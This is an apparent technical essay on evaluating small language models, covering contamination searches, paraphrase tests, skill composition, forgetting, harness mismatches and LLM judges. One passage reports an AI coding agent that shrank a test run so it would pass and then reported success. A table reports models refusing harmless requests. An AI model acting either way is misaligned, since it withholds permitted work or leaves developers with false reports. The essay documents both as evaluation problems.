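Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for text similar to test questions. They represented each text as a vector and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way. A language model then checked the closest matches. Every test question in MBPP, a set of programming problems, had at least one match with the same underlying task. Searching for shared runs of 13 words would have removed 0.1% of the matching pairs, and all the standard filters together would have removed 0.57%.

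Embedding searches can match questions that aren't duplicates and rank true duplicates low. Of the pairs that Spiesberger and colleagues sampled with a cosine similarity above 0.8, between 60% and 85% were true duplicates, and the rest only looked alike. Only 28% of the CodeForces programming problems had a duplicate as their closest match, but 76% had one somewhere in the top 100. An embedding search also can't detect that the training and test questions share one author's habits, since no particular pair of questions has to be close.

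Another approach is to compare the model's score on the original questions with its score on paraphrases. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried this on copies of Llama-2-7B that earlier researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. Those models scored 18.7 percentage points higher on the originals than on the paraphrases, after subtracting the gap for a clean model. The subtraction was needed because paraphrases can be harder than the originals, and on one benchmark this lowered clean models' scores by about 21 points. The method missed models trained on the paraphrases themselves, but a gap of 33.4 points between their scores on paraphrases and on newly written questions revealed them.

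### What happens to scores on fresh questions

Much of the work on new test questions starts from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school maths problems. In 2024, people wrote new problems of the same kind for GSM1k. GSM-Symbolic then turned 100 of the original problems into templates and made 50 variants of each. It reported that scores dropped across 25 models and concluded that the models could not really reason.

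*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test on 20 of those models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Only eight showed a statistically significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the original questions, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of the eight models. New questions can therefore be harder for reasons unrelated to memorization.

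A larger successor, *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues, 2026), corrected the templates, translated them into other languages and tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. On average, the variants still lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 26%, which would take a score of 80% down to 75%. Since the templates come from GSM-Symbolic, larger numbers may explain part of this drop too.

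If small models rely more on familiar wording than larger ones do, their accuracy should drop more when the wording changes. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Question, Different Answers* with paraphrases of 989 GSM8K problems. The table shows accuracy for one family of models.

| Qwen3 model | Original wording | Average over all wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 62.7% | 58.3% |
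| 1.7 billion | 83.1% | 77.4% |
| 4 billion | 90.8% | 85.6% |
| 8 billion | 93.2% | 87.0% |
| 14 billion | 94.6% | 89.0% |
| 32 billion | 94.2% | 88.9% |

The drop is about five points at every size. Faulty paraphrases may cause part of it, since human checkers agreed that the two wordings had the same meaning in only 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks didn't change their conclusions.

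Other comparisons are mixed. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), which added typing errors and other small changes to French questions, the larger models in each family lost less accuracy. Heavy typing errors lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 4 points. *LANTERN* (2026) found larger models slightly more robust on MMLU, but on MuSR, Phi-4 had the largest drop, 9.8%, while the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B improved slightly. Weak models may drop less because they have little accuracy to lose. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on paraphrased versions of six benchmarks. Scores fell significantly, but the ranking stayed fairly stable. All of these studies used single questions, and rewording may affect small models differently over a conversation.

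Fresh questions sometimes barely lower scores. Cheng and colleagues generated new versions of four maths benchmarks and gave them to 16 large models. The average score rose by 0.35 points on GSM8K and fell by about one point on Beyond-AIME, which is hard but not widely used. But it fell by 14.2 points on the 2024 problems from AIME, a well-known American competition, and by 7.1 points on the 2025 problems, which had been public for less time. In Xiao and Cheng's comparison of original and paraphrased questions, the typical gap across 47 public models was zero.

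I think these results fit together if what matters is whether a model can do the task without its memory.

The large models could solve grade-school problems whether or not the problems were in their training data, so changing the numbers didn't lower their scores. Schaeffer and colleagues' small models couldn't solve competition problems at all, and their scores fell sharply when the numbers changed. The 17-million-parameter model with 48 memorised pairs is much closer to these small models.

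A developer who writes fresh questions should spend the effort on new templates instead of refilling old ones. If a test has k templates with n questions each, the variance of its average score is roughly

(σ² + E[q(1 − q)]/n) / k,

where q is the model's success rate on one template, E is the average over templates and σ² is the variance of q between templates. More questions per template shrink only the second term. In Enevoldsen and colleagues' data, differences between templates already made up 93% of the variance at 20 questions per template, so going from 10 questions to 20 reduced the standard error by just 3%. The new questions also stay fresh only until the developer starts using their results to choose between versions of the model.

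## Can a model pass every tier and still fail to combine them?

In the 2026 forum thread *How can a small language model learn open conversation?*, a developer describes training a small model through 22 named stages. The early stages covered definitions and checking whether statements were true. Later stages covered recognising types of turn, telling a request from a question about meaning, and repairing mistakes. The stages went well, but in open conversation the model couldn't reliably combine what it had learned.

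This is one person's report, and the thread contains no test scores or transcripts. At least five explanations fit the report, and several could be true of the same model.

| Possible explanation | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| The model can't tell which skill a message calls for | It does well in each tier's own format, but badly when users word the same requests plainly |
| It learned a surface cue in place of the skill | A familiar phrase or layout triggers the wrong kind of reply |
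| It can use each skill alone but not two together | It handles "Good morning!" and "What's 7 plus 5?" but not both in one message |
| Later stages damaged earlier skills | Old tiers fail when the developer runs them again |
| It is too small or undertrained | It predicts ordinary conversation poorly, whatever the format |

### How small error rates add up

Some failures would occur even if every skill worked as well in conversation as in its own test. Suppose a good reply needs five skills, each of which works 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that a reply succeeds is then 0.95⁵, or about 77%, and the chance that ten such replies in a row succeed is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

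The independence assumption affects the 77% success rate for replies much less than the 8% success rate for conversations. If no two skills ever failed in the same reply, 75% of replies would succeed, and if all five always failed together, 95% would. But if the bad replies all fell in the same conversations, 77% of conversations would have no bad replies, instead of 8%.

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested whether 15 large models fail different requirements independently within a reply. The models had to write texts that met up to 12 requirements, such as avoiding a letter or using an exact number of paragraphs. Failures were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.07 between two requirements. But the pass rate for each requirement fell as Vasileva added others, from 71% alone to 41% with eight. A test of a single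 skill can therefore overstate how often that skill works alongside others.

The models met all eight requirements 5.7% of the time, compared with the 0.08% (0.41⁸) expected if they met each one independently at the average rate of 41%. Pooling different models can produce such a gap. If half the models met each requirement 80% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, the average would still be 41%, but about 8% of texts would meet all eight.

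Success at one step can also make later steps easier. In *Sanzaru* (2026), teams of models had to agree on how to cut the right wires. They succeeded 79% of the time when the task needed one cut. If each cut were independent, they would have completed five cuts 31% of the time, but they did so 52% of the time, because a team that got the first cut right could reuse its method.

### Choosing a skill and carrying it out

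For a message that needs one skill, the probability of a good reply is roughly

P(the model chooses the right skill) × P(it carries the skill out, given that choice).

Tier tests usually measure only how well a model carries out a skill, not whether it chooses the right one. If every definition question starts with "Define:" and every truth check ends with "True or false?", the format indicates which skill to use. A model that carries out its skills correctly 99% of the time but chooses the right one only 60% of the time without these cues would score about 99% on such tests and 59% on plain messages.

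*Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) shows how large the difference can be in image classifiers. The researchers trained networks to recognise handwritten digits in five stages, with two new digits in each. A network trained with a method that protected the parameters most important for earlier digits scored 99% when it was told which pair each test image came from, but 21% when it had to choose among all ten digits. That is about what it would score by recognising only the last pair. A network trained on all ten digits together scored 98%. During training, the staged network never had to tell a digit in one pair from a digit in another, much as a model trained in separate tiers may never have to tell a greeting from a request for a definition.

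Language models can make a similar mistake with examples in the prompt. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 12 models, most with 7 to 70 billion parameters, could combine two word tasks. The prompts included examples of each task and of the two combined. One task replaced words with their opposites and the other swapped their order, so the combined task turned "Rich Humble" into "Proud Poor". Adding more examples of the separate tasks generally made the models worse at the combined one. The models often did only one of the two tasks, and they chose which examples to follow mostly by the symbols that marked each task rather than by the words themselves.

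### When skills fail together

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Vasileva traces work on it back to Lake and Baroni in 2018. Press and colleagues measured how often language models can answer the parts of a question but not the whole. In 2023 they reported a gap of about 40%, which did not shrink as models got larger.

A model can fail to combine skills even when it doesn't have to choose between them. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), researchers trained each skill separately, as a small add-on block for frozen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and always supplied the right blocks in the right order. One skill shifted digits to the left, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swapped neighbouring digits, turning that result into 66747328. When the models applied the two skills in separate calls, their average accuracy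 ranged from 88% to 100%. When they had to apply both in one call, no model averaged above 7.6%.

Training a skill alongside other blocks helped mostly when it was used with those same blocks. On one model, median accuracy reached 98%, then fell to 12.7% when the researchers substituted separately trained blocks for the same skills. These percentages don't carry over to staged fine-tuning, which changes one shared set of parameters, but they show that good scores on two skills don't guarantee a good score on the two combined.

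The remedy may be to train on combinations. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, left one skill out of the reinforcement-learning stage of a text-manipulation task. Adding examples of that skill alone did not fix the resulting weakness, but adding examples that combined it with other skills did. This suggests that the developer on the forum should write conversations that use several of the 22 skills at once before adding a twenty-third stage. The conversations should also be in ordinary language, because in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on formal versions of a task brought only modest gains on natural-language versions.

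### How blocks of training data teach unintended cues

A model can also learn a tier's wording as part of the skill. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts from four subject areas, giving each area its own sentence structure. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 93% when a fact came in its usual structure, but 42% when it came in another area's structure. It still scored 90% when the researchers replaced key words with their opposites, which should have changed the answer. The 13-billion-parameter model did no better, falling from 94% to 40% when the structure changed.

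*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, February 2026) describes how this happens in full-scale chat models. Developers assemble the data for the later stages of training from separate blocks, each meant to teach one behaviour. Each block also has accidental features, such as a favourite word or layout. The examples demonstrate the behaviour but rarely show when not to use it, a problem called underspecification. An accidental feature may then trigger the behaviour. Earlier research on such shortcuts, which Geirhos and colleagues reviewed in 2020, mostly concerned tasks where the right feature was well defined. It is much harder to define which messages call for a contradiction or a piece of code.

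The researchers built a program called SURF to find these failures. It works as follows.

1. A person describes an unwanted behaviour, such as contradicting a user who is right.
2. A language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five features from a long list, such as "uses formal vocabulary".
3. The model under test answers, and another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails.
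4. Features that appear in the worst cases gain weight, so the next round uses them more often. The program repeats this for up to about 20 rounds.

The table gives the percentage of the 75 final prompts in each search that produced the unwanted behaviour.

| Unwanted behaviour | Tülu 3 | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of a harmless request | 97 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 |
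| Analysis that ignores the user's needs | 100 | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 |
| Wrong contradiction | 85 | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 |
| Needless code | 47 | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| Needless maths | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 |

These figures don't measure how often ordinary users would see failures, because SURF searches for them. When the researchers reworded the worst prompts, most searches still had average failure rates in the tens of percent, so the failures didn't depend only on exact wording.

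A model's answer can depend on the exact wording of the question. Haiku 4.5 answered "no" every time when asked "Is 2+5=7?" but never when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?" An arithmetic tier that used only the second wording would have missed this error.

Murray and colleagues looked for the causes by using a second program, TURF, on Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published its training data. TURF finds the 1,000 training-reply features most similar to the unwanted behaviour, then counts which features the matching prompts share. Tülu 3 tended to write code when a prompt used formal language. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in its data, and 85% of those uses came from one set of coding exercises. The model also sometimes said that its maker, Ai2, had made other companies' models. Only 220 of its 940,000 training prompts were about its identity.

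Another block contained about 250 questions like "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", which the model was supposed to reject. It also learned to reject questions with true premises, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The researchers retrained models with different mixtures to check the cause. Removing the false questions reduced the wrong denials, and so did adding true ones with correct answers.

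These tests used single messages. Adding earlier exchanges before the Franklin-style questions made the wrong denials less common, so a cue that causes errors at the start of a chat may matter less later in it.

Developers may struggle to spot such cues by reading their data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked machine-learning researchers which behaviour a dataset would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a leading language model. Many of the datasets came from a search for surprising effects, so ordinary training data may be easier to judge.

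### Whether later stages erased earlier skills

A very small model can completely forget earlier tasks as it learns new ones. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a model with 2 million parameters on addition, then reversing digits, sorting them, and a second kind of addition. Its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed as it learned the next. They then had the model generate examples of its old tasks before each new stage and mixed them into the training data. This method, called replay, eliminated the forgetting.

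Failing a tier doesn't show whether a model has lost the skill or just stopped using it. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. But after the new training had finished, retraining the model on half of the old questions, in a single pass, restored accuracy on the other half to about 96%. The answers to that other half were not in the retraining data, so the model must have kept them.

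Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how both kinds of loss can occur. New training can shift the model's internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction. This hides the facts but leaves the differences between them intact, so the model can recover. Smaller changes to the representations of individual facts build up more slowly and erase those facts.

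The developer on the forum could use Zheng and colleagues' test on any early stage that the model now fails. Even if the model still passes all 22 stages, forgetting could have damaged an ability that no stage tested, such as continuing ordinary text.

### Too small, or too little training

The forum developer downloaded GPT-2, which they described as "an empty shell", and enlarged it to 24 layers with a vocabulary of about 120,000 tokens. If the model otherwise follows GPT-2's design, it has roughly 425 million parameters. That is more than the 151 million in the model described earlier, so size alone is unlikely to explain why the developer's model fails at simple conversation.

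Too little training is a more plausible explanation, at least if "empty shell" means the parameters were untrained. Marek and colleagues put efficient pre-training at 7 to 20 tokens of text per parameter, which would be about 3 to 8.5 billion tokens for this model. Even 1,000 tokens of definitions and examples for every vocabulary entry would total only 120 million. The developer doesn't say how many tokens were actually used.

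More training on ordinary text would help show whether the model is undertrained or has run out of capacity. With replay, an undertrained model should keep improving on held-out conversation without getting much worse elsewhere, whereas a model that has run out of capacity has to get worse at something else to improve. Marek and colleagues saw this tradeoff in a 6-million-parameter model already trained on 100 billion tokens of English and Spanish. Even with replay, it could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English.

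### A test that mixes the tiers

A developer can look for most of these problems with one set of new questions.

1. Write 40 new items for each tier, avoiding templates from the training data.
2. Put each item in two forms: the tier's usual format and a plain message. The plain form drops labels, stock openings and instructions about how to answer. "Define: drizzle" might become "my daughter asked what drizzle is, what do I tell her?"
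3. Add messages that look like one tier but belong to another. "What's up?" resembles "What's rain?" but is a greeting.
4. Add messages that need two skills, along with each half as a separate message.
5. Run everything in random order through the real chat program, with a fresh chat for each item and the same settings throughout. The order can't affect the model when every chat starts empty, but shuffling stops the harness from giving each tier its own hidden instructions.
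6. Have someone judge every reply by the same standard. For each bad reply, record which tier it would have suited.

In an invented example, a model gets 194 of 200 items right in the usual formats but only 116 in plain wording. If it still carries out a chosen skill 97% of the time, it is choosing the right skill about 60% of the time. The 84 bad replies can be used to check this explanation. If most are good definitions given in answer to greetings and sums, the model is choosing badly. If they are gibberish, it probably can't handle ordinary language.

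The developer should compare scores tier by tier as well as overall. In *CapTrack* (2026), average scores barely moved after further training, while some abilities got much worse.

Plain messages may also be harder in themselves, so another model should answer both forms as a control. Murray and colleagues did this with 1,500 logic questions, which they rewrote in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises. Tülu 3's replies became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B had different training data and its accuracy hardly changed, so the new style had not made the questions much harder in themselves.

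## Do the tests run and score what the user sees?

A developer can write good, untried questions and still learn little from them if the harness runs a different program from the one users open, or if the scorer passes replies that users would reject.

### How the harness can differ from the chat program

A small project often runs its model in two places, a test script and a chat window. These are the differences to look for.

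| Part | How a difference can change replies |
|---|---|
| Chat template | A missing marker or an extra space gives the model text unlike its fine-tuning data |
| Tokeniser, which splits text into tokens | Two versions may split the same message differently |
| Sampling settings | Only one of the two programs may penalise repetition or sample at random |
| Context limit | The chat program drops the oldest messages once a conversation gets too long |
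| Compressed weights | Rounding the parameters changes the token probabilities slightly |
| Compiled build | Other software runs the same parameters and has bugs of its own |

Rounding can change a whole reply. Suppose the most likely opening word has a probability of 0.20 and the end token has 0.19. The model's raw scores for the two differ by ln(0.20/0.19), or about 0.05. If rounding shifts that difference by more than 0.05 in the end token's favor, greedy decoding picks the end token first and returns an empty reply.

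nkthebass, in *tinybrainbot-100m-v3-chat*, describes a chat model with 100 million parameters for which several of these differences arise. The developer ran its benchmarks on 32-bit parameters, but the file for desktop chat programs holds 16-bit ones. The card also warns against repeating the benchmarks in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, because its multiple-choice mode gives lower scores. It doesn't say how much lower, or why. Someone who switched programs between two versions of a model could mistake that gap for a loss of skill.

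The model's recommended settings include a penalty on repeated tokens, which a chat program applies only if it reads the settings file. The benchmarks can't show whether the penalty works because they generate no text. The model can also process only 1,024 tokens at once. If each exchange takes 80 tokens, a conversation exceeds that limit during the thirteenth exchange, which a test with one message per chat never reaches.

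A simple check is to run the same ten conversations through the harness and the chat program and record the token IDs that reach the model. The two lists should be identical, and their markers should match those in the fine-tuning data. Comparing the markers with the fine-tuning data would have exposed the extra space in Alpha 60M's software.

### What TinyGPT's tests missed

TinyGPT is a small model that people can train inside a web browser. It continues text in the style of Shakespeare and doesn't chat, but its history shows how a project's careful tests can still miss what its users see. The developer wrote a reference version in Python, then two versions that run in the browser, one on the processor and one on the graphics chip. The project page, *TinyGPT* (2026), reports parity checks on all 24 routines for the graphics chip. A parity check gives a routine and its reference version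 the same input and compares the results.

TinyGPT's *Session Retrospective* describes a problem with training in the browser that these checks didn't find. The loss stopped falling at about 2.45 nats, whatever the size of the model, which looked like the limit of what the design could learn. Two days of searching the graphics code turned up no errors.

The cause was the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The browser's default was 0.003, but the Python reference used 0.0003. For months, everyone who trained with the default settings had used steps ten times too large. After the correction, a model with 9.6 million parameters reached a training loss of 1.30 in 5,000 steps and wrote readable imitation Shakespeare. The project didn't measure loss on held-out text, so some of that improvement could be memorisation.

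The parity checks gave correct results for the arithmetic, but no test compared the browser's default settings with the reference. The retrospective proposes adding one.

The default training text was wrong too. Users expected Shakespeare, but the text box held an 863-byte paragraph about TinyGPT. Anyone who trained a model without supplying their own text got one that had memorised that paragraph and had a very low loss.

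A third mistake concerned the larger models. The "XL" size had passed a test in Node, which runs browser code outside a browser, so the developer believed it worked. That test had loaded the 32-bit build of the program, but the browser uses a separate 64-bit build for XL and above. A new test that loaded the 64-bit build in Node failed before doing any arithmetic, because two parts of the program represented memory addresses differently.

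A TinyGPT study guide contradicts part of this, reporting that the 64-bit build runs well in Node but crashes in the browser when the program needs more memory partway through a calculation. The two accounts can't both be right about Node, but either way the passing test was no evidence that XL worked in the browser.

The study guide also describes a faster matrix multiplication routine that gave correct results when tested in isolation. In a full training run, it produced a loss of 88.67, compared with 2.94 for the older version at the same step. The project now accepts a new routine only if 50 steps of real training stay within 5% of the reference.

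People and tools can also change a test to make it pass. TinyGPT's *Working Session Q&A Log* describes an AI coding agent that cut a run from 15 training steps to 5 to avoid a memory crash, then reported success. The developer restored the 15 steps and recorded the failures. A test harness that saves its settings with every result makes such changes easier to spot.

### Similar failures in large chat services

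Companies with far more staff and testing have missed faults of this kind. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three faults in the systems that run its Claude models made replies worse in August and September 2025.

- Some requests went to servers set up for much longer conversations. This affected 0.8% of one model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how the company spread its traffic.
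- A configuration error gave high probabilities to unsuitable tokens, so a few English replies contained Thai or Chinese characters.
- A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the decline that users were reporting. The company says this was mainly because it relied on noisy evaluations and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer can still pass. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

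The first fault would have been hard to find with an ordinary benchmark. At a rate of 0.8%, it would lower a score of 80% by only 0.64 points, even if it ruined every reply it affected. Chance alone typically moves the score on a 1,000-question test by about 1.3 points. Anthropic's remedies included using more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on the systems that serve users.

The company had another set of failures in March and April 2026, in its coding assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. From then on, the program deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past code review, automated tests and use by the company's own staff. The company also added a line to the hidden instructions asking for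 shorter replies. Several weeks of testing showed no harm, but a broader set of evaluations later found a 3% drop on one test.

Anthropic responded by asking more of its staff to use the exact public version of the product. The developer of a small model can do this much more easily, by sending every test message through the released chat program.

### How a model can rank answers well and write nonsense

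Even in the right program, a test may never ask the model to write anything. Many multiple-choice tests work like this.

1. The harness takes a question and several possible answers.
2. It adds one answer to the question and runs the model over the whole text.
3. It reads off the probability that the model gave to each token of the answer.
4. It averages the logarithms of those probabilities, so that long answers don't lose merely for being long.
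5. It repeats this for the other answers and gives the model a point if the correct one has the highest score.

The score is the negative of the loss on the supplied answer, measured by teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding tokens at every step. The model therefore can't loop, stop too early or wander off the subject during the test.

The greetings tier in the invented example at the start worked this way. Here are made-up probabilities for one of its items, "Hey, how's your morning going?"

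| Supplied reply | Token probabilities | Probability of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Good, thanks!" | 0.03, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.0045 |
| "Go away now!" | 0.001, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.00001 |

The friendly reply is 450 times as probable as the rude one, so the model passes easily. But suppose "Morning" has a probability of 0.55 as the first token, and the rest of "Morning is the part of the day before noon" then follows almost for certain. Greedy decoding produces that definition every time. Plain sampling produces it about half the time and "Good, thanks!" about once in 220 attempts. The two supplied replies have a combined probability of less than half a percent, and the test doesn't score anything else the model might write.

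A likelihood score can also improve greatly before the text becomes usable. Munene reports in *I found a bug that made my LLM look 14x better* that the perplexity of a model with 14.7 million parameters fell from 2,184 to 153 on a fixed set of cybersecurity texts, but its output still included "The login page is used to the login page's name of the login page".

### Multiple-choice scores against written answers

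*Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation* (Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares five ways of finding out which answer a model would choose. The comparison used questions about irony, metaphor and other indirect language, and four models that are now old.

- The model wrote its own answer, and the researchers graded it by hand.
- They compared the probabilities of the full answers.
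- They labelled the answers and compared the probabilities of the labels.
- The model rated each answer on a five-point scale.
- They compared embeddings of the question and the answers.

Labels worked best for three of the four models, and written answers worked slightly better for the fourth. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 did especially badly when it had to write an answer or when the researchers compared full answers. The choice of method seemed to matter more for weaker models, although the researchers judged this by eye from their charts.

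In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues found that the choices in a multiple-choice test can give away the right answer. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to pick the correct answer without seeing the question. It scored 83% on a benchmark where guessing gives 50%, and 41% on another where guessing gives 10%.

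The proposed alternative is answer matching. The tested model is given only the question and writes an answer. A second model then checks whether that answer agrees with a reference answer.

To compare this with other methods, Chandak and colleagues needed verdicts they could trust. They used hard maths problems, for which a rule-based program can check the answers, and tested a model with 7 billion parameters. They measured agreement with the program by Scott's π:

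π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the share of verdicts that agree and Pₑ is the share expected to agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

| Scoring method | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by a model with 671 billion parameters | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by a model with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| Judging by the 671-billion-parameter model without a reference answer | 0.72 |
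| Asking the tested model about each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice, with all options shown | 0.26 |
| Comparing the probabilities of options the model can't see | 0.07 |

The last row uses the method described step by step above. This method may work worst for maths, because the model normally works through a problem in writing before it answers, and comparing probabilities skips that step.

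The model's accuracy was about 50% when it was asked about each option separately, close to the 52% from answer matching. But the two methods often disagreed about which questions the model got right. A plausible average is therefore weak evidence that a scoring method works.

People also graded answers to two other sets of difficult questions. A model with 4 billion parameters, used as a matcher, agreed with these graders almost as well as they agreed with each other, so a small team can use this method. But it needs prompts with one correct answer, which rules out greetings. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of their questions to meet this condition. They also didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher by listing several answers.

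### When a cheap score is good enough

Developers want to check a model many times during training, but generating text is slow. In *From Understanding to Generation*, Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025) asked whether a faster score could replace one based on generated text. They converted four benchmarks that require written answers into multiple-choice questions, and also tried measuring only the probability of the correct answer. They followed eight base models with 1 to 7 billion parameters through training.

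The table shows how closely each cheap score rose and fell with the score for written answers, as a correlation averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Probability of the correct answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| General knowledge | 0.87 | −0.58 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| Programming | 0.86 | −0.19 |

Multiple-choice scores tracked scores on written answers fairly well on all four benchmarks. The probability a model assigned to the correct answer tracked them only in maths, where the supplied answers included the working. On general knowledge, that probability tended to fall as the written answers improved. The multiple-choice and probability tests cut testing time by a factor of more than 35 on average.

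Chandak and colleagues checked whether the methods agreed about individual answers, while Hangya and colleagues checked whether average scores moved together, so both results can be true. If a model's multiple-choice score climbs from 40% to 60% while its score for written answers climbs in step from 2% to 6%, the two scores are perfectly correlated, but the model still gets 94% of the written answers wrong.

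Scores that take little compute are therefore useful for following a training run between occasional tests of written answers, though Hangya and colleagues advise against dropping those tests. Their evidence doesn't extend to conversation, because they studied base models answering benchmark questions, and none of the benchmarks measured whether a model could reply to small talk.

### Keyword checks that pass wrong answers

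The easiest way to score written text is to search it for a word or phrase. The table shows how a search for "Jane Austen" scores invented replies to "Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*?"

| Reply | Check | Fair verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Jane Austen." | Pass | Pass |
| "It wasn't Jane Austen, it was Sarah Palin." | Pass | Fail |
| "Jane Austen was written by Pride and Prejudice." | Pass | Fail |
| "Jane Austen Jane Austen Jane Austen", and so on to the length limit | Pass | Fail |
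| "Austen did, in 1813." | Fail | Pass |

Checks for numbers have a similar flaw. A search for "12" also finds it in "112" and "2012" unless the program matches only complete numbers. An empty reply passes every check for things a reply must *not* contain.

These errors don't affect all models equally. Let a be the true share of good replies, m the share of good replies that the scorer fails, and f the share of bad replies that it passes. The measured pass rate is then

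a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f.

Suppose a check never fails a good reply but passes 30% of bad ones. A model with 90% good replies would score 93%, while one with 20% good replies would score 44%, more than double its true rate. Weaker models produce more bad replies that the check can pass by mistake, so small models gain the most from a lenient check.

A developer can estimate m and f by grading a random sample of perhaps 100 replies by hand and comparing those grades with the scorer's. The sample should include both passes and failures. It should be redrawn for each new version of the model, because a version that has started to loop may pass a keyword check far more often than one that gives short wrong answers.

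### Language models as judges

Open conversation has no reference answer or keyword to check replies against, so developers often ask a large language model to grade them. Its grades can vary from one run to the next.

While training small models from scratch, Giles Thomas found that an LLM judge can give the same answer different scores (*Writing an LLM from scratch, part 30*, 2026). He fine-tuned nine models to follow instructions and had GPT-5.1 score their answers from 0 to 100 by comparing each with a correct one. When one of his models claimed that Sarah Palin wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, the judge usually scored the answer zero, but sometimes slightly higher, with the explanation that Palin is at least a real person. Because Thomas scored each model separately, one model could score lower than another only because the judge was stricter in that run.

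To fix this, Thomas saved every model's answers before scoring any of them. He then put all the answers to each question into one prompt, in shuffled order, and asked for a score for each answer. One model dropped from fifth place to eighth. He had also fine-tuned the models again to collect the answers, so the new way of judging may not explain the whole change.

*Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32l* gives better evidence. Thomas had a newer judge score the same saved answers from 13 models three times. No model's scores differed by more than about two points, and the order stayed much the same, but every model got its lowest score in the third run. So it was fairly safe to compare models within a run, but it would have been unfair to compare one model's score from the first run with another's from the third.

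Fine-tuning the models again and collecting new answers changed the results more than judging the old answers again. One model fell from sixth place to tenth. Another, which had the fourth-lowest loss of the 13 models, came last in three of the four rounds and tied for eleventh in the other. A developer who repeats only the judging will underestimate how much the results can vary.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how much a judge's verdicts vary by having two OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each, on 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its majority verdict. It took 11 votes on average to match the 50-vote result 95% of the time. Yagubyan chose pairs that were close in quality, so a judge should be steadier when it compares a sensible reply with gibberish.

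One of the two judges favoured whichever answer it saw first on 21 of the 29 tasks. Collecting more votes doesn't remove a bias like this, and a developer can only cancel it out by showing each pair in both orders.

Comparing answers side by side can also make a judge easier to sway with style. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took the answer that a judge liked less and rewrote it to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time when it compared the two directly, but only 9% of the time when it scored each one alone. The judges had 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones did no better on average. Thomas's judge sees all the answers together but scores each one against a correct answer, so it is hard to say how much this problem would affect his results.

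Judges also tend to be too generous about content. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found that judges put style ahead of factual accuracy. Chandak and colleagues studied strong judges that had no reference answer and found that more than 80% of the judges' errors were accepting wrong answers. By the formula for keyword checks, these errors also inflate the scores of weak models most, especially those that write fluently but get things wrong.

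A developer can also add the same set of replies to every batch: the known bad ones suggested earlier for checking a scorer, and a polite one that ignores the question. If the scores for these replies change, the judge has become harsher or more lenient since the last run.

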